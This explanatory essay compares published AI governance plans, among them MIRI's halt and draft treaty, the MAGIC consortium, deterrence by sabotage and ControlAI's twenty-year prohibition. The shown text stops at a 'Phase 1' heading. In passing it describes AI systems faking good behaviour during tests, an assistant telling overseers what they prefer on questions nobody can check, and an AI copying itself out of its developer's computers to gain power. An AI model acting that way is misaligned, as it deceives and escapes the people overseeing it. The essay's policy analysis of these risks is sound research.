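# How published AI strategy documents rank a global halt against joint and national AGI projects

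## The options and the documents that compare them

Between 2023 and 2025, several research and advocacy groups published plans for how governments should handle AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Some groups want an enforced worldwide stop. Others want states to build such systems together in one shared project, or expect rival powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. A fourth option, a race by one country to build the most capable AI first, also has prominent advocates, but these documents mention it mainly to argue against it. The disagreement is partly political, and it may also be partly about how hard it is to make a very capable AI system do what its builders intend.

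### Terms

Definitions vary between authors, so it helps to fix one set. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, supply a glossary that fits most of this literature. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI; the views are those of its Technical Governance Team, not of the whole institute.)

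Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is about as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Barnett and Scher's example is a system that could take over any human remote worker's job. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities, such as science, the economy and war. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) note in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that AGI has no agreed definition and that some people use the term to mean superintelligence.

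Alignment means giving an AI system the objectives and constraints its developers intend. An aligned system in this sense is obedient but not necessarily good, since an AI perfectly aligned to a dictator would do what the dictator wanted.

Loss of control means that AI systems disempower humanity, possibly to the point of extinction, while pursuing goals people do not share. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also include a slow version, in which companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody can take back control of decisions. Lock-in means that a harmful political order or set of values becomes permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. Putting all AI under one authority may make loss of control less likely but lock-in more likely. Barnett and Scher concede that the mechanisms for stopping AI projects worldwide could themselves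 serve authoritarian ends.

Compute means both the specialised chips that developers use for AI and the number of operations those chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters here because training a leading model takes many chips, and inspectors can find and count these physical objects much more easily than they can track algorithms.

### The four options

A halt is an enforced worldwide stop on developing and deploying the most dangerous AI until the work can resume safely. Barnett and Scher think that could take decades. They see too little political will for a halt at present, so they first want an Off Switch, their term for the monitoring, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous projects if they decided to.

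A joint project is one AGI project that several states run together. People often compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the strict version, which Hausenloy and colleagues propose, the shared facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally build advanced AI. Member states would prohibit all other training runs above a set amount of compute (the suggested limit in 2023 was $10^{24}$ FLOP). In a looser version, states would pool money and researchers while companies and other governments carried on as before. Only the strict version includes a halt for everyone outside the consortium, so it would have whatever enforcement problems a global halt has.

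A national project is one state's government-led effort to build AGI or ASI before its rivals. It is usually compared to the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher describe an American project that aims to keep powerful AI away from adversaries and advance the country's own systems. If the resulting ASI were aligned, the government could use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor could effectively resist. It could then shut down competing projects and set the rules for everyone else.

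Under deterrence by sabotage, states hold back rivals' AI projects by threatening to disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival nearing AI dominance could respond with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre, and since every state would know this, none would try to become dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Their full strategy adds measures to keep AI weapons from terrorists and to strengthen each state's economy and military.

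One of these options can lead to another. If Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium could not prove its systems safe, it would stop building, and the world would then have a halt. Deterrence requires states to watch each other's AI projects closely, and Barnett and Scher suggest that enough monitoring could come to resemble their Off Switch. The best first step for governments can therefore differ from the best final outcome, and a ranking of one may be a poor guide to the other.

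Two of the documents also consider leaving AI companies largely alone. Both use this option as a baseline, and neither finds it tenable.

### A scale for alignment difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is, using a ten-level scale of difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* introduced the scale, building on an informal thread by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, and *How difficult is AI Alignment?* revisited it about a year later. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align "transformative AI", which is close to AGI as defined above. The techniques become more elaborate at higher levels, and most of the later ones build on earlier ones.

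At levels 1–3, the methods developers already use are enough if applied carefully. At level 2, for instance, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. Failures at these levels resemble ordinary software bugs. For example, a system might learn to maximise reported satisfaction when its developers wanted it to help people. Someone notices the problem, and a patch usually fixes it.

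At levels 4–7, good behaviour during training is no longer reassuring, because a system that understands its situation may have learned to please its overseers. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates this with an imaginary assistant that answers accurately wherever someone could check. When a user asks whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, which human experts cannot settle, the assistant gives the answer its overseer would prefer. The methods that would suffice at these levels are still experimental. They include scalable oversight (level 4), which helps people supervise work too difficult for them to judge unaided, and interpretability (level 6), which involves examining the model's internals for processes associated with deception. At level 7, AI systems routinely defeat even these methods, though researchers can still contain the systems and learn from experiments on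 them.

At levels 8–10, experiments no longer help. Capabilities arrive so suddenly that methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones, and a single failure may be irreversible. At level 8, researchers would need to work out in advance how AI models generalise from their training. At level 9, they would have to replace deep learning, the approach behind today's leading systems, with something fundamentally different. At level 10, aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle.

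The scale is useful, but it is only ordinal. Level 6 is harder than level 3, which doesn't mean it is twice as hard, and an average of several people's ratings would mean very little. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests there may be big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and presents the whole ordering as a personal attempt that is open to correction.

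It also measures only the technical problem. Misuse remains a risk even when alignment is easy, because a national project with perfectly obedient AI could still start a war. Misuse then makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

"Enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes, or, more modestly, one that can align an AI useful enough to reduce the danger, say by doing alignment research itself. Two people could agree on every technical fact and still give different numbers because they interpret the word differently.

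### Five documents

The table lists the main documents by date. Staff at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, wrote *A Narrow Path*.

| Document | Authors | Options compared | Option preferred | Assumption about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, October 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues | One exclusive joint project, against auditing AI systems after developers have built them | Joint project, with a ban on all other advanced AI | Nobody understands current "black-box" models well enough to align them; safer designs look possible in theory |
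| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | ControlAI staff | No side-by-side comparison; one plan in three phases | Twenty years without ASI, then stable international oversight, then AI under human control | Nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people |
| *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, December 2024 | Martin and colleagues | Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage, Global Moratorium | None in all cases; it depends on alignment difficulty and on the time left | Ranges over the whole 1–10 scale |
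| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | No restraint, a voluntary halt, a monopoly project, deterrence by sabotage | Deterrence by sabotage, with nonproliferation and competitiveness | No one-off technical fix exists; fully automated AI research at full speed would by default end in loss of control |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, May 2025 | Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt, US National Project, Light-Touch, Threat of Sabotage | Off Switch, leading to a halt | A hard problem that may take decades |

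More proposals have appeared since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that would postpone ASI, potentially for decades. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

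In the table, only Martin and colleagues use the ten-level scale, so any number for the others is inferred from their wording. Barnett and Scher write that researchers cannot properly inspect the motivations of AI systems and do not know how to, even in principle. That suggests the top band, or perhaps the upper end of the middle one. Hausenloy and colleagues want to restrict training by today's black-box method, which sounds like level 9, but their consortium would begin by experimenting on the largest current models.

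The view of Hendrycks and colleagues fits the scale worst. They compare controlling a population of fast-improving AIs to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, and they doubt that any fixed technique could do it. The scale's levels are defined by which technique would suffice, so none of them matches this view.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of the five documents scores a halt, a joint project and a national project side by side, and the joint project gets the least comparison. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for one without comparing it to a national project or deterrence, and they don't address whether the accompanying moratorium is politically feasible. Barnett and Scher's four scenarios don't include a joint project. They mention a collaborative project similar to CERN as one way the world might proceed after a halt, but largely leave the matter to the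 future. Hendrycks and colleagues give the idea one sentence, which describes it as a less-cited variant of the monopoly strategy that has attracted less interest from policymakers, but gives no reason to think a joint project would fail.

Martin and colleagues use "Cooperative Development" to mean many developers working under national and international rules, with the more trustworthy ones kept in the lead. This differs from a joint project because the work is not gathered in one place. The closest option to a joint project in their analysis is a coalition of allied nations, which they place under Strategic Advantage along with the US acting alone. A consortium that includes both the US and China does not fit well under any of their three headings.

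The word "halt" also covers different proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers agree to stop once AI crosses some danger threshold, with no means of verification and no threat of force to back the agreement. Barnett and Scher propose a collectively enforced halt, with monitoring in place beforehand. Some objections to the voluntary version may also apply to the enforced one, for example that armed forces want exactly the capabilities a halt would forbid, but a case against the first is not enough to reject the second.

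No leading advocate of the national project wrote any of these documents. Barnett and Scher base their version on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They admit that they may have misrepresented other people's scenarios.

All this makes it risky to combine the rankings into a single order. Barnett and Scher rank a halt above deterrence, while Hendrycks and colleagues do the reverse. The two rankings partly contradict each other, but they also refer to different halts. Readers have to infer where a joint project falls in either ranking from the reasons given for other choices.

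### What kind of evidence this is

The documents offer their authors' qualitative judgements. None of them contains a model that turns assumptions into probabilities of catastrophe, and no government has yet carried any of these strategies through to AGI, so there is no track record to consult. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario low, mid or high on four kinds of risk and say that the ratings are their own analysis, "mainly following from the general description of the scenarios". Martin and colleagues' chart of preferred strategies also records opinion. It assumes a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies, an assumption they call unrealistic. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nuclear history, so their argument depends on whether an AI project resembles a nuclear arsenal in the ways that matter for deterrence.

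The documents are not independent of each other. Barnett and Scher take their sabotage scenario largely from *Superintelligence Strategy* and name Martin and colleagues' analysis among the previous work most similar to their own. When two of these documents agree, it may be partly because one group had read the other's work.

The documents are more useful as statements of what each ranking depends on. In their appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions they expect readers to dispute, and say their plans would change if these turned out to be substantially wrong. The feasibility of a halt comes first on the list, ahead of alignment difficulty. A later item claims that it would be about equally bad for China or the US to reach ASI first, because the ASI would probably be misaligned either way. Anyone who thinks alignment is easy has to drop that claim, and then it matters who wins the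 race.

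## MIRI's case for a halt

Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mainly as a research agenda. They sorted about 400 open questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They want one, Off Switch and Halt, and consider the other three reckless. Six months later, they and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would put a halt into effect.

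### Four scenarios and their ratings

In the Light-Touch scenario, governments leave AI companies to run their own development and perhaps help them guard against theft. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the paper, describes this as similar to the actual situation in April 2026. The other scenarios are the halt, an American national project and deterrence by sabotage.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks: loss of control, lock-in, misuse, and war. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for instance by making a biological weapon. War means a catastrophic conflict between great powers over AI.

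| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They don't justify the sixteen ratings one by one, but their descriptions of the scenarios supply most of the reasons.

Under a halt, nobody builds the AI systems that could escape control. The monitoring that enforces it would also expose a terrorist group's AI project, which keeps misuse low, and states that have agreed to stop have less reason to fight over who is ahead. MIRI rates the risk of lock-in as Mid because somebody has to control the world's AI chips and could abuse that control. It calls this risk "relatively low" if many countries set up the halt together, and more severe if one country imposes it after winning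 a race.

The national project does well only on misuse, because a single guarded project can keep its technology away from terrorists. Racing leaves little time to notice problems, so the risk of losing control is rated High. Rivals would probably see the project as a weapons programme and might threaten war or sabotage. If the project went to plan, one government would have power that nobody could check. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, including loss of the lead and an authoritarian power grab.

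In the Light-Touch scenario, companies rather than governments race each other, so loss of control is just as likely. Misuse is High because some developers release powerful models openly and others have theirs stolen. War is only Mid because a commercial industry alarms China less than a military project would. Lock-in is Mid in the hope that many developers would spread power more widely, but Barnett and Scher doubt this because they expect great economic inequality anyway and a group that wanted to seize power would still have ways to do so.

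Threats of sabotage slow AI development, which lowers the risk of losing control to Mid. That risk stays above Low because two countries that had stopped fearing each other could still rush to superintelligence for the money. The risk of war is High because an exchange of cyberattacks could escalate to strikes on data centres. Misuse is Low only if projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies and saboteurs. Barnett and Scher don't explicitly explain the Mid rating for lock-in. Presumably, a balance between rivals prevents any one of them from dominating while it lasts.

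No other scenario is rated better than the halt in any column, but the ratings appear to describe a halt that is already working. Barnett and Scher put the difficulty of achieving one in a separate list of drawbacks, along with slower benefits from AI and the admission that a halt is "not a complete strategy". They suggest using the time gained for a joint project, improving human intelligence, emulating whole brains on computers or looking for kinds of AI with better safety properties.

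### The off switch comes first

The off switch is the capacity to stop AI projects, and a halt is the use of that capacity. Barnett and Scher imagine it under the control of an authority such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. It could allow several levels of restriction, since stopping a terrorist group from misusing a model might call for narrower measures than stopping an AI that had escaped from its developers. A first version might cover only the United States.

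Once someone uses the off switch, Barnett and Scher expect up to three stages.

Acute risk mitigation deals with an emergency already under way, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Such an event could serve as a warning that persuades governments to act, if people survive it. MIRI considers it wiser for governments to skip this stage by halting AI development before an emergency happens, because there may be no warning before the catastrophe itself.

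A short-term pause would last months or years, giving states time to negotiate and build a more durable arrangement. The US could begin alone if its lead were large enough, which would also show other countries that it was willing to make sacrifices. Otherwise, it would have to pause at the same time as China. MIRI's later treaty paper estimates that, as of 2025, the US could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

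A long-term moratorium has to cover the whole world and could last decades or even centuries. It would still allow many kinds of AI, such as narrow systems for medical research, and the list would grow as researchers learned what was safe. Governments would lift it when they had justified confidence that further development would not end in catastrophe.

Asking for the capacity first makes sense when there is little support for a halt, since a government can agree that the world should be able to stop AI development without agreeing that it should stop now. The off switch would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology, so people who dismiss the risk of misaligned AI may still have reason to support it. Because it takes time to build, governments that waited until they were convinced of the danger might have to work out inspections, laws and a chain of command in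 the middle of a crisis.

This is a sensible way to avoid an argument nobody is ready to settle, but it may avoid less of that argument than Barnett and Scher hope. They write that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to have the ability to stop, but they also name winning over key decision-makers as the hardest part of building the off switch. A state that expects to win a race has little reason to help build an off switch for it, even one that nobody plans to use yet.

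The two goals also need different amounts of agreement. Inspectors can count chips even if no one has decided what would trigger a halt. To use the off switch, governments would have to agree on who gives the order and how many false alarms they can tolerate. Barnett and Scher leave both questions open.

### What hard alignment does in the argument

Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is hard and refer readers to other work for the argument. They call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and much of their ranking follows from this view.

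The national project is the clearest case, since the US can gain a decisive strategic advantage only from a superintelligence that does what the US government wants. If the system is misaligned, the government will have used its lead to build something it can't control. MIRI argues that even if the US won the race, the AI systems would eventually hold the power. This is why Barnett and Scher claim that no one wins a race to ASI.

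Racing makes alignment harder because a team needs to move slowly to notice and solve problems. A team under pressure from a rival will tend to fix only the easiest ones. It may not know that it has failed, since a capable system could fake good behaviour during tests.

The difficulty of alignment is also why Barnett and Scher want to stop AI development outright rather than regulate it, as governments do with most dangerous technologies. They argue that a rule allowing more capable AI but forbidding misaligned AI can't work at present, because researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a system is misaligned. An inspector can measure how much computation went into a system but can't determine what goals it has. The only enforceable rule is then a crude one that also blocks harmless projects.

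For the same reason, MIRI rejects the more hopeful endings to the Light-Touch scenario. In one, American companies gain such a lead that the US can impose its terms. In another, defensive technology makes everyone else's AI tolerable. In a third, the US and China monitor each other while both gradually improve their systems. In every case, somebody continues to build more capable AI, so a good outcome requires alignment to be fairly easy.

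In the treaty paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's team argues from a weaker premise. They still think alignment is probably hard, but they also note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that this is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. On this view, even a reader who thinks alignment will probably succeed should favour a halt.

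More readers will accept the weaker premise, but it isn't enough to justify a halt. The 10% is an estimate of the risk from future AI progress in general, and the choice of strategy depends on how far a halt would reduce that risk and what new dangers it would create. Someone who thought an attempted halt would probably collapse into a secret arms race could accept the 10% and still reject the treaty.

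### The ratings if alignment were easy

The table below adapts Barnett and Scher's table to a world where alignment is easy. They published no such version, and the new ratings are not theirs. The adapted table assumes levels 1–3 on the difficulty scale, where existing methods are enough if developers apply them carefully, and keeps the other assumptions. The clearest changes are in the column for loss of control.

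| Scenario | Loss of control, as published | Loss of control, if alignment is easy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Nobody builds the dangerous systems in either case |
| US National Project | High | Low or Mid | The methods work, but a project in a hurry may apply them badly |
| Light-Touch | High | Mid | Many developers compete, and one careless company could be enough |
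| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | Development is slower, and the systems that do get built are easier to control |

The national project's rating doesn't drop straight to Low because Barnett and Scher list the possibility that alignment is easy and a rushed project still fails. How far the rating drops depends on how much care the alignment methods need and how close the rival is.

The risk of misuse would hardly change, and its rating in the Light-Touch scenario would remain High. Developers could train their systems to refuse requests from terrorists, but once a company releases a model openly, other people can retrain it.

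The risk of war stays High for the national project. The Chinese government would fear extinction if it expected American superintelligence to be misaligned, or American domination if it expected the system to be obedient. Either fear could lead to sabotage or an attack. It is hard to say which would be stronger, but the fear of domination doesn't require China's leaders to accept any disputed theory about AI.

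Lock-in may get worse if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, a government that tries to rule the world through superintelligence will probably lose control of it. Easy alignment removes that obstacle for governments and companies alike. The treaty paper warns that if a private firm built an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That would justify raising the Light-Touch rating from Mid to High.

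Even with these changes, the halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column. It still ranks first on these four risks if alignment is easy, because war and lock-in already count against the alternatives. But its advantage is much smaller, because loss of control is the risk that Barnett and Scher expect to end in extinction, while the treaty paper says humanity could probably survive the others. With most of that risk gone, the downsides of a halt start to look large. A halt lasting decades would delay whatever medicine and wealth advanced AI could provide, and none of the four columns includes that loss.

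If alignment is easy, it also matters who wins the race. A reader who trusted the US government with that much power would rate lock-in under a national project as Low or Mid, leaving the risk of war as the remaining objection. A reader in Beijing would be unlikely to agree with that rating. Choosing between a halt and a national project therefore requires a view on how rivals would respond and who can safely hold such power, as well as on how difficult alignment is.

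The halt's Low rating for war might also be too low if alignment is easy, because a state that cheated could then win control of the world. Each state would have more to gain by cheating and more to fear from others doing so. When everyone expects superintelligence to be misaligned, cheating on a halt is self-destructive, and states share an interest in preventing it.

### Assumptions that would change the plan

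Barnett and Scher's appendix groups disputed assumptions under twelve headings, one of which is alignment difficulty. Most of the other headings concern politics or technology, and different assumptions under several of them would change the table even if alignment were as hard as MIRI believes.

A halt is feasible only if enough countries are willing to agree to a long one and there are technical means of enforcing it. Otherwise, the halt in the top row of the table is ruled out, and the best available option is in one of the other rows. Barnett and Scher also assume that work on those other scenarios would do little to reduce their dangers. Someone who disagreed might work on making a national project safer, and Barnett and Scher include research questions for that purpose.

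Barnett and Scher expect defensive technology to lag behind attacks, and their main example is biological weapons. If defences could keep up, the Light-Touch scenario would lose its High rating for misuse, and a world with many AI powers might be stable. They also assume that China will notice an American push for superintelligence and react. If China stayed passive, the national project would be much less likely to start a war.

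Barnett and Scher also assume that AI capable of catastrophe will arrive within years or decades, and they expect the step from roughly human level to superhuman to take less than ten years. If such AI were centuries away, building an off switch would not be urgent. They further assume that advanced AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, but not easily. Superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example, because no technology could stop a submarine from retaliating. In that case, a national project would run all its risks without achieving its aim.

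Barnett and Scher worry about misrepresenting other people's scenarios. This matters most for the national project, which they consider extremely dangerous. They say that earlier descriptions are often vague, and they invite corrections and ask for more detailed plans that might work.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

In the May paper, Barnett and Scher left the design of the off switch open and listed it among the most important questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a possible design in a full draft treaty with commentary. Much of the treaty is modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign it soon. They present it as an end goal and suggest approaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

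An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the US and China, and MIRI's team believes no AI agreement can work without both. Both would have to approve every active decision, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that handles inspections and technical rules. The head of this body could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join the coalition, and powerful ones might gain seats on the council.

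The main limits apply to training runs, the computations that create or modify an AI model. Post-training is further training of an existing model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
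| Training below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared facilities open to inspection |

(The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.)

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. MIRI's team set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. The Technical Body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

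The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and would need roughly two years to perform $10^{24}$, so a small group with unmonitored chips could break the main prohibition only very slowly. Countries would have 120 days to find larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

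People could keep using existing AI models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and released many of them openly. No treaty can recall the released models, but the separate limit on post-training would make it illegal to improve them substantially.

Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. MIRI's team cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a run at the unsupervised limit of $10^{22}$ FLOP could produce what takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is credited with about two years' worth of improvement on its own.

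The agreement would therefore also restrict research that leads towards more capable general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI's team thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea and would rather avoid it, but sees no other way to keep the limits from becoming obsolete. Even with these restrictions, the agreement might fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

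If a country openly broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project. The halt would then start to resemble deterrence by sabotage, except that many states would have agreed on the rules beforehand. The May paper's Low rating for war depends on how rarely the coalition would have to disrupt projects.

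The agreement would last until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. MIRI's team would accept a joint project at that stage. For now, they oppose any project to build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to align it.

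MIRI doesn't think solving alignment would be enough on its own. Even if a solution came quickly, MIRI expects world leaders to want at least several years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The case for some halt therefore depends less on alignment, but it is harder to see why those problems would justify a halt lasting decades.

### What the treaty would cost

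Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. It would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and inspections could leak sensitive information. It would also create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since governments would gather chips in a few places, monitor training and track researchers.

MIRI responds to concerns about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse than a halt, estimating that one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that alignment succeeds. If alignment fails, as MIRI thinks likely, those few people won't stay in control for long. The danger of human tyranny is therefore a stronger argument for a halt among readers who are optimistic about alignment than it is on MIRI's own view.

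A shorter halt might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research. MIRI's team says this might work with much more caution than developers currently show, but considers it an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, more capable ones are more dangerous to build, and either kind might not be trustworthy enough to do the work. The team says a five-year pause might still reduce the risk substantially, but prefers an agreement that can last for decades because leaders can shorten it if the problem turns out easier than expected.

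As a compromise, MIRI's proposed agreement leaves existing chips intact, so a country that broke it could move quickly toward superintelligence. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but would also take away the AI services people already use. MIRI's team hopes that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. If they aren't, leaders might have to choose between tolerating a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

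The 2026 conference version of the paper keeps the same thresholds and acknowledges the same drawbacks. It adds that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. MIRI's team still considers the agreement technically sufficient if governments adopt it soon. Waiting would make it harder to enforce, as more chips spread around the world and new methods let developers improve AI without large training runs.

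## ControlAI's case for a twenty-year prohibition

MIRI's treaty has no fixed end date. A year earlier, in October 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a prohibition lasting at least twenty years. The plan, written by a team led by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, starts from the assumption that AI could cause human extinction. It aims to solve that problem for two decades and leave the world politically stable. It calls for countries to coordinate the response, citing the dangers of one country imposing it on the others.

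The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws that prevent the development of AI nobody can control. In Phase 1, Stability, they create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers work out the science needed to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

ControlAI's introduction states that nobody has a method for controlling something more intelligent than people. Developers also can't predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before they build it, so they could create an uncontrollable system by accident. Someone could accept that no control method exists today and still place the problem at almost any level of the difficulty scale from 4 upwards, since the methods that would work at those levels are still experimental. Phase 2 gives a better idea of how hard ControlAI expects the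 problem to be. It calls for a new science of intelligence and for AI that engineers design to be safe from the start, which suggests level 8 or 9. Level 10 doesn't fit, because the plan ends with people in control of very powerful AI.

### Phase 0: Safety

ControlAI would ban the development of superintelligence outright. That ban would be hard to enforce on its own, because inspectors who waited for proof that a system was superintelligent would act too late. Phase 0 therefore also sets four conditions that target the steps that could lead to superintelligence.

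| Condition | Danger it addresses | How a regulator would recognise a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise | An AI plays a "major role" in research or development that improves AI |
| No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment | A system escapes the computers and restrictions its developers chose | The developer cannot show that the system lacks this ability or will not use it |
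| No unbounded AIs | Nobody can predict what a system will be able to do | The developer cannot state the system's limits in advance and defend them |
| Limited general intelligence | A system becomes superhuman at general tasks | Training uses more compute than the licence allows |

The first condition has the most detailed test. A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would violate the condition, but a coding assistant that corrected typos or wrote trivial functions would not. The condition covers only what ControlAI calls found systems, which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation. Modern neural networks are an example, because a training program, rather than a person, adjusts their billions of numbers until the network performs well. Programs that people write line by line are exempt, even if they help to improve AI.

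The tests for escape and unboundedness depend more on the developer. Before deploying a system, a company would have to give a safety justification, a reasoned case that the system stays within the permitted limits. Models above certain compute thresholds would also need a licence. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Mechanisms built into chips could help enforce the rules.

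National regulators would run this system with "adequate independence from political decision-making". They could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI cites precedents such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where companies run their own review boards and compliance training to meet legal requirements.

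Much AI work would stay legal. The prohibition would not affect ordinary software or smaller models that lack the forbidden capabilities. Larger models would be allowed with a licence and a valid safety justification, as long as they stayed below the limit on general intelligence. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task well, fits these rules most easily. Miotti discusses its benefits in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the plan.

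MIRI's treaty relies on fixed compute limits, while ControlAI relies more on requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. The result may be much the same for the most capable systems, because if nobody can predict what a system will do, nobody can write a valid safety justification for it, and the licensing rule becomes a ban. ControlAI's approach is more flexible for weaker systems, and it would allow more as safety research improved, without new negotiations over the limits. However, a regulator has to judge each justification, and the company that wrote it wants approval and usually knows the system better than the regulator does.

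### Why at least twenty years

The prohibition is meant to give people time to build the institutions of Phase 1 and the science of Phase 2. The twenty-year figure is best understood as a requirement that the policies be strong enough to prevent superintelligence for that long. The executive summary doesn't derive it from an estimate of how long the institutions or the science will take.

This is a demanding requirement, because better algorithms weaken a compute threshold. If the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's team cites continued for twenty years, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take

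$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{20}} \approx 3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which a single H100 chip could perform in less than a second. The trend is very unlikely to last that long, especially if AI systems can't help with the research. But even if the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, it would be more than three thousand times lower after two decades.

There will also be many more chips to watch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which compares what several such plans would need to work, cites forecasts that compute suitable for AI will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, but each reduction would bring more ordinary work under the licensing system.

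Compute limits could therefore support a pause of a few years much more easily than a twenty-year prohibition. The longer period also requires the ban on AIs improving AIs, which removes one source of faster algorithms. Human researchers could still look for better methods under that ban. MIRI's treaty would restrict some of their work too, which is more intrusive but better suited to a prohibition lasting decades.

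### Phase 1: Stability

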